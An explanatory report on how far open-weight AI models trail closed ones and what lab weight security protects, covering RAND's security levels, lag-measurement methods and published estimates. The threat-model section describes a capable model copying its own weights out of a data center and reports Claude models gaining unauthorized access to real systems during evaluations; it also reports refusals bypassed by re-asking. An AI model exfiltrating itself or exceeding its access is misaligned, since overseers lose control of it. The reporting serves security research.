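# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and what that leaves for lab security to protect

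## What are open weights, and what is lab security meant to protect?

Open-weight AI models are models whose developers publish them, once trained, as files that anyone can download and run. Closed models stay on computers under the developer's control, and customers use them through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). The best closed models have been more capable than the best open-weight ones, but open-weight models have tended to match them some months later. That delay affects how AI companies protect themselves against theft, because the most valuable thing they guard is the same kind of file that their open-weight competitors give away.

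### Weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. A model can have up to trillions of them. A much shorter specification, the architecture, defines how the numbers combine. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer and picks the next token (a word or piece of a word), then repeats the calculation for each token after that. It doesn't need the training data or the training code to do this, because whatever the model gained from them is already in the weights.

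Copying a model is therefore far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights avoids that cost but still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

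Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion weights fills a few terabytes, so running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialized chips. He adds that a commercial AI product also includes tools, an interface and methods for making the model work longer on a hard question. A thief who copies the weights gets nearly all of the capability but has to supply these other parts.

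### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, though people often call it that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. It also describes a fully open national model, for which a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code. Weights alone let outsiders run a model, modify it and train it further. With the data and training code as well, they can study how the developer built the model and try to rebuild it. The difference matters little for security, because someone can misuse a model without its training data.

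The distinction between open-weight and closed models matters much more, because a developer that doesn't release its weights can still monitor how people use the model after launch and refuse access to some customers. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which it had caught people abusing its Claude models. In April 2026, it limited the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, hoping to prevent a wave of serious cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026).

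A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model too. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people download more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

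Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with further training, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight models that people have modified for that purpose. Further training isn't always needed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI also describes the benefits of open-weight models, which users can run privately, adapt to their own work and rely on without fear that a supplier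 will change or retire them.

### The main developers in late 2026

The main developers of closed models are American: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The leading open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax and StepFun. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, by Mozilla's count. The division is not strict, since OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

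A joint advisory issued in September by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuses the same six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a very large scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can do this by sending the model questions, without access to its weights, so even the strongest protection of the weights doesn't prevent it.

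### What weight security guards against

Weight security covers measures to stop outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying a closed model's weights. A successful theft releases the weights without the developer's consent, though perhaps to only one party at first. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, perhaps two, and refers to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

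The possible thieves differ greatly in what they can do. Criminal groups have skill but limited money and patience. Insiders already have access to the building. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. States can combine hacking with spies, bribery and coercion, and can spend far more than any criminal. Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

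Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on the highest level of AI security, also wants labs to treat the model as a new type of insider threat. A capable model running inside a company's systems might try to copy its own weights to a machine elsewhere. To do so, it would need to be able to get into computers without permission, which current models can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models could reach the internet because the test environment was misconfigured, and Anthropic had deliberately left their cyber safeguards off. Breaking into someone else's system is probably easier than copying oneself out of a guarded data center, but the two draw on the same skills.

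Using a model without permission also differs from stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Mythos Preview, among other models. The route had been open for several weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have contained the problem this way.

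### Algorithmic secrets

Labs also hold unpublished training methods, design choices and experimental results that help them make better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats this knowledge as a separate thing to protect. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen methods would help a thief build later models as well as the next one, provided the thief has the chips and data to train them, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model.

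Weights and algorithmic secrets call for different defenses. Weights are enormous files that almost nobody, even among a lab's own researchers, needs to handle directly, so a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast data may leave. An algorithmic secret may be a few lines of code, or a sentence that one engineer says to another. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of such secrets would cost too much, and would rather put the big investments into protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend compartmentalization, so that fewer people know the whole of any method, but concede that the strictest versions would restrict how researchers travel and talk to one another. Weights and secrets also aren't fully separate, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

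### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that the field commonly uses for lab security. The scale sorts attackers by ability and defines each security level (SL) by the attacks a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
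| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind they can carry out over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the world's most capable states |

Each level has a list of minimum measures. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At SL5, the stored weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

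RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state that had made stealing the weights a priority. A rating of SL4 or SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would happen in an attack.

### What level the labs have reached

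Companies do not publish their security level, so it has to be estimated from partial evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in eleven published company policies. How well companies carry out their policies is harder to establish. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some still far below. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, placed the leading companies broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with a few SL4 measures, including a rule that only approved programs may run.

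The most recent assessment is no more favorable. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing two people familiar with the matter who said both companies stood at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed this and said that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the source for these details, adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

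Anthropic's objection is fair, since an outside review can miss defenses that a company keeps quiet about. But the company agrees with its critics on the most important point. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Faisal, describes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. According to the same report, no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against these attackers. It seems safe to conclude that the leading labs can keep out most criminals but that a determined state could probably get in.

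Work on closing the gap is under way. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company updates every few months, sets a target of July 1, 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be workable within one or two years, but by October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The timing still looks tight, because Anthropic also considers it plausible in the roadmap that AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. A model that capable would be worth stealing, and it could exist months before the hardening is due.

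### The question

Some people deny that model weights are worth this effort to protect. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, compares them to the source code of the Unix operating system, which its owner guarded for years until Linux, a free alternative, made the secrecy irrelevant. RAND left published models out of its study because securing one copy of a file is useless once everyone can download another. A lab's best model is not public, but something close to it may be within months. How much a lab still achieves by guarding its best weights depends first on how far behind the free ones are.

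## How is a capability gap turned into a number of months?

To find out how far behind an open-weight model is, analysts take its score and look back for the first closed model that scored at least as high. The time between the two releases is the lag:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − first date on which a closed model had at least the same score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker, applies this formula to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the company's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so that was the lag. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

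The nine points between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 are the score gap, which compares the best open and closed models on the same day. It can change a lot while the lag hardly changes. If a lab had released a far better closed model the next day, the score gap would have jumped, but the lag would have grown by only a day, because GLM-5.2 would still have matched GPT-5.4. Months are also easier to use than points, because points on different indexes have no fixed relation to each other, and a lab that wants to know how long its best model will stay ahead needs an answer in months. The score gap is still useful because it indicates how much better the closed model is in the meantime.

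### Crossing thresholds on one benchmark

The formula needs a score, and the simplest source is a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model gets, say, 62% right. An analyst can set a threshold at every five percentage points and, for each one, count the months from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does.

One open-weight model can reach several thresholds at once. Suppose closed models passed 50% in January and 60% in May, and the first open-weight model to reach 50% arrives in September with a score of 62%. The lag is eight months at the 50% threshold and four months at the 60% threshold. The formula above would use only the highest level that the new model matched, so it would give four months or less. Averages over thresholds tend to be longer because they include older levels that open-weight models were slow to reach.

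At any moment, closed models have crossed some thresholds that no open-weight model has, and for these the analyst knows only the minimum lag. Dropping them can mislead if the analyst sorts the results by the closed model's release date. Among the thresholds that closed models crossed last spring, only the ones that open-weight models matched quickly have a finished lag. Recent lags therefore look short, and open-weight models seem to be catching up even if they are not. Sorting by the open-weight model's release date avoids this error, but it shows only how long open-weight models took to reach their current levels. The analyst still has to forecast how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

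Single benchmarks have two other weaknesses. First, few of them cover every model. The lag comes out too long if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, and too short if the missing model is a closed one. Second, a benchmark can't be used to distinguish the best models once they all score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months.

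### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A combined index lasts longer than a single test, but a plain average of scores would be misleading because models are run on different tests. A model run only on easy tests would look better than one run only on hard ones. Schools and examination boards have the same problem when students sit different exams. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers at the same time.

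The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that links a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. As C rises above D the expected score climbs toward 100%, and as C falls below D it drops toward zero, in an S-shaped curve. The slope, a, determines how steep the curve is. Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

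| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty level, but models far above that level all score near 100% and those far below it all score near zero. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

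In Ho and colleagues' version, a computer starts with the same guess for every model and benchmark, predicts all the scores, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit as closely as possible. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs. That was enough because two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise in capability that it finds over time comes from the scores.

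The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine the zero point, and for a similar reason they can't determine the size of a point. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index started, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR.

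Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything about a model, but it does capture a good deal. They fitted a line between capability and METR's task lengths on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, then tried it on the rest and found a strong correlation (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which recommends item response theory for AI benchmarks, warns about another assumption, that once we know a model's ability, its success on one item tells us nothing more about its success on the next. Some AI benchmarks probably violate this assumption.

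A single lag figure based on a general index can hide differences between skills. Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking ability, and its *Open-weight models* page puts the lag there at six to seven months as of October 2026.

### An example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It has an ECI of 151.6 in the data behind *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. The closest earlier closed model, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, scored 150.2. Kimi K2.6's lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

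On the day K2.6 was released, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The score gap rose to almost eight points, while the lag grew from 153 days to 156.

Points can also be converted into months using the rate at which scores rise. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days. At that rate, a gap of 6.1 points is a little over five months, close to the answer from the release dates. The two methods won't always agree so well, because the closed frontier advances in jumps. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, came out in January 2026 with a score of 148.22, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro. The first closed model to score at least as high was GPT-5, which gives a lag of 173 days.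 If K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, o3-pro would have been the first match, and the lag would have been 231 days.

Scores are uncertain by much more than a tenth of a point. The interval for K2.6 in the May data runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to match it would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would be 256 days, or more than eight months. At the top, K2.6 would have beaten every closed model then available, so there would be no lag.

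This range is too wide because it allows for error in K2.6's score but not in the closed models' scores, and the scores share many of the same errors. If the index underestimates a benchmark's difficulty, correcting that should raise the scores of all the models that did well on it, and their order may not change. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet the May data give it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6, slightly wider than K2.6's. Much of that width must be uncertainty about the whole scale, which affects every model's score.

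Edwards and Emberson compare models in pairs, so an error that raises both models' scores cancels out. They draw a random sample of benchmark scores from their data, allowing repeats, recalculate the whole index, and check whether the open-weight model beats the closed one. They repeat this for many samples and count the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it wins in at least 5% of them. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. If they required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average would be six months. Both averages come from the same scores, so the two-month difference is due to the choice of rule.

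A later version of the index treats the two reference models' scores as exact, so each interval shows the uncertainty in a model's score relative to theirs. In Epoch AI's updated table, K2.6 scores 151.0, with an interval from 149.4 to 152.6. The central estimate is still 153 days, and the simple range narrows to between five and a little over eight months.

The choice of index can matter as much as these statistical errors. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but nearly seven months behind in the same Epoch table, where its first closed match is Gemini 3 Pro. The difference can also go the other way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, 130 days behind on the Progress Index, another Artificial Analysis scale. On the ECI, its first closed match is OpenAI's o1, released only 34 days earlier. One model's lag on one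 index is a rough figure, and it would be unwise to read much into a difference of a month or two.

### Lag at release and current lag

The lag described so far is the lag at release, measured on the day an open-weight model comes out. The current lag grows each day that no better open-weight model comes out. Raschka, an AI researcher, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was 93 days old, so the current lag was 93 days even though neither model had changed.

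The current lag therefore grows by a day every day and falls only when an open-weight model matches the closed model it is measured against. In Epoch AI's May data, for example, Kimi K2.5 was 173 days behind at release. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 overtook it in early April but scored slightly below GPT-5, so the closed model to match stayed the same and the lag kept growing, reaching 255 days by April 19. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day, and the lag fell to 153 days.

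Because of this, an analyst who averages the lag over days will get a larger number than one who averages over releases, even with identical scores. Between the release of K2.5 and the day before the release of K2.6, the current lag averaged 214 days, 41 more than K2.5's lag at release. If new leaders appear at regular intervals and each is equally far behind at release, the average current lag exceeds the lag at release by half the interval. Edwards and Emberson average over days. Raschka and *How far behind is open-source AI?* report each model's lag at release, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's average.

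The average lag also depends on which releases count. *How far behind is open-source AI?* includes only the 23 of 324 models that beat every earlier open-weight model. Including weaker releases would make the average longer, because they usually match older closed models.

The lag at release is more useful for defenders who want to know how long a capability stays out of public reach, since it ends on the day anyone can download an equal model. The current lag better shows how old the best free alternative is on the day of a theft.

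### Biases and their direction

Some errors push the measured lag consistently one way. The best known is leakage, which happens when questions from a public benchmark get into a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to the kind of task that a benchmark contains. Both raise the score more than the underlying ability. If this happened equally across all developers, the lag would hardly change. But Edwards and Emberson point to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and think it plausible that the developers of these models tune harder for public ones. If so, the measured lag is too short. Even two undeserved ECI points, at 26 days each, would shorten it by 52 days.

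Companies may also publish only their most flattering results. Whether this makes the gap look smaller or larger depends on whether open-weight or closed developers do it more. Epoch AI tries to reduce the bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike.

Weak elicitation makes the lag look too long. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through its settings, instructions and tools. Ho and colleagues note that outside sources of benchmark scores generally don't test every model with the same setup. There is an extra risk with open-weight models, because evaluators often use them through hosting companies. Epoch's data include results obtained through Together, Fireworks and Novita. If a host sets up a model badly, the model scores lower, so it appears to match an older closed model than it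 really does. Evaluators can check for this error by trying a second host, so it is probably easier to correct than leakage.

The choice of date can make the lag too short or too long. Developers sometimes announce an open-weight model before they publish its weights, and counting from the announcement makes the lag too short. Epoch's table dates Kimi K3 from July 16, 2026, the day of its announcement, whereas Raschka counts from the day each model's weights became public. Counting from a closed model's announcement instead of its release makes the lag too long. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, so an open-weight model that matched o3 would seem 117 days further behind if the analyst used the earlier date. For questions about security and misuse, the right date for an open-weight model is the day its weights come out, because nobody outside the company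 can run the model on their own machines before then.

The last bias comes from closed models that the public can't use. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Edwards and Emberson add that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Mythos, whose release Anthropic limited in April 2026, is not among the frontier models in Epoch AI's table for that spring. If a closed model reaches a level months before any public one does, the lag is measured from too late a date and comes out too short. Published lags therefore leave out unreleased models that a thief inside a lab could take.

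## How far behind are open-weight models in general capability?

Estimates published since October 2025 put the best open-weight models anywhere from two to ten months behind the closed frontier. The estimates mostly compare the same models, but they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Early estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that open models were about a year behind. TIME gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which matched the first version of GPT-4, released about 16 months earlier. Early in 2025, Epoch AI compared scores and found that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and by 29 points on hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5). DeepSeek-R1, which came out on January 20, 2025,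 soon made that comparison obsolete.

The one-year figure was right about GPT-4 but overstated the distance to the frontier. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Epoch AI's later index rates it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. The gap to the frontier was so much smaller than the gap to GPT-4 because closed models had hardly improved since GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. A developer that caught up with GPT-4 had therefore nearly caught up with the best closed models. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasons at length before it answers.

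### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months (three in the headline), with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models at each ECI level that both groups had reached since January 2023, then averaged those times. It counted statistical ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, matched GPT-4's 126 after about 14 months. Since the average is still only 3.5 months, open-weight models must have reached many other levels much faster. The score gap averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

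Epoch AI's May analysis found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch calls the lag slightly larger than the October estimate, but the difference is too small to show a trend. The October interval includes four months, and the May analysis averages over days instead of levels, which can by itself lengthen the measured lag.

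Four months is also the low end of what the May data support, since Epoch's stricter rule gives six. The eight-point score gap equals almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. So on Epoch's index, open-weight models were probably closer to six months behind that spring than to four.

### One model, two months behind or eight

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the eight-month figure, an upper bound, comes from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. UK AISI suggests the estimates may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models harder for well-known benchmarks like those in the index, or because open-weight models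 are worse at long tasks, which METR's tests include.

Estimates disagreed even more about DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 2.2 months old, on the Intelligence Index, which is the shortest lag *How far behind is open-source AI?* has recorded. DeepSeek's own published results also put the model about two months behind. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it roughly level with GPT-5, and so about eight months behind.

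CAISI (2026), as the center is known, ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the scores using a simpler version of Epoch's method that lets tasks differ in difficulty but not in slope. V4 Pro did well in mathematics and science. On one mathematics test it scored 97%, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison. It did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles (46% against 79%), on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%), and on a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%). Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

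CAISI weights its five fields equally, however many benchmarks each contains. The puzzles and the hacking challenges are each the only benchmark in their field, so together they make up two-fifths of the result. Someone who mainly wanted a model for science questions would reasonably estimate a shorter lag. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. Both have an interest in the outcome, since CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead and DeepSeek has a model to sell. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking and gave no lag in months.

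### Public and private tests

The most direct evidence on why the tests disagree comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks. Nine are public and eight are private, meaning their questions are not openly available. The study uses the threshold method and collects about 110 lags. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

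Leakage and tuning for public tests are the obvious explanation. Both can affect closed models too, but the study suggests that closed developers care relatively less about benchmark scores and have more varied data, including feedback from business customers. The study also suggests that tuning shortens the measured lag on private tests, though less than on public ones, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to contain. If so, the lag on real work would be longer than even the private tests indicate, though the study presents this as speculation.

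Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service, to keep their questions secret, so bad hosting is more likely to lower scores on these tests.
- Closed developers have had some access to the "private" questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and has most of its problems. The ARC puzzles pass through the closed developers' own services during testing. Two versions of each are in the study, so this affects four of the eight private benchmarks.
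- Private tests may simply cover harder subjects for open-weight models. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning are private, so it can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject.
- Six of the nine public benchmarks rely at least partly on scores that developers or users submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, this is true of every open-weight score that set a lag.

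The first two would make the private lag look too long, and flattering submissions would make the public lag look too short, so the real difference between the two lags is probably smaller than the measured one.

Poor hosting can't explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The evidence for leakage is less clear. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, but by 34 points on the private PortBench, which is consistent with leakage. However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, shows almost the same drop, from 73% on the public test to 41% on the private one, compared with 74% to 44% for V4 Pro.

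OpenAI may have tuned its small model for public benchmarks as well. But it seems at least as likely that SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. When scores cluster near the top, a few extra points from leakage or luck can erase months of measured lag. Leakage probably explains part of the difference between public and private test results, and public tests that have become too easy make its effect larger.

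### Long tasks and furniture

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated from METR's data on task length that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months. In its fit, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can at any given time. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so it takes them about 4.4 months to increase it by a factor of 1.74. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. It makes the open-source browser Firefox and campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in finding a short lag, although it also publishes results that favor closed models.

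Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is about half of the upper bound that UK AISI took from METR's tests a year earlier. Open-weight models may have improved at long tasks since then, but there may also be too little data to tell, so the figure deserves less weight than its decimal place suggests. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, the last Chinese model that METR had tested by then was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. It performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old.

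A test of spatial reasoning supports a longer lag. Epoch AI asked models questions about 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Sixty photos is a small sample, but few developers are likely to train their models on furniture assembly, so tuning probably had little influence on the result.

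### The forecast for December 3, 2026

The boldest prediction is based on the Intelligence Index. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) plotted the lag on that index and found that it had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026, about six months after he wrote.

Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, did not really believe his title. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

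On that day, Raschka checked the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Dborin used a different index, so this isn't an exact test of his line. But a lag of zero would have required an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.2, and K3.1 Pro was 31 points short. K3.1 Pro led Ergo by only 14 points, but its lag was almost three months shorter.

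The line was misleading partly because of coding, where open-weight developers had cut their lag by more than a year. With one or two months of lag left, further progress in coding could no longer reduce the average lag as quickly.

The forecast was also very sensitive to the choice of data, and adding less than two months of data moved it by about half a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* records the longest lag on the Intelligence Index as 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A straight line from there to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches a lag of zero in September 2026. If the line ends instead at GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, it reaches zero in late March 2027.

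Even the starting point of 9.8 months is doubtful, because the Intelligence Index rates old models on today's hard benchmarks, where they score so low that their order is partly noise. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the first closed models to match DeepSeek V3 were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 105 days before it. A trend that starts from that lag of 3.5 months has little room to fall. The study of 17 benchmarks found its shortest lag around the release of DeepSeek-R1, less than a month after V3.

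Mozilla's doubling times are also a poor basis for predicting when open-weight models will catch up. In its fit, open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

### A defensible range

| Published | Source | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
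| Nov 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | Several benchmarks | about 12 |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Late 2025 | UK AISI | Intelligence Index; METR task lengths | 4; up to 8 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks; eight private | 4–6; 8–10 |
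| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| June 2026 | Dborin | 18 benchmarks | just under 5 |
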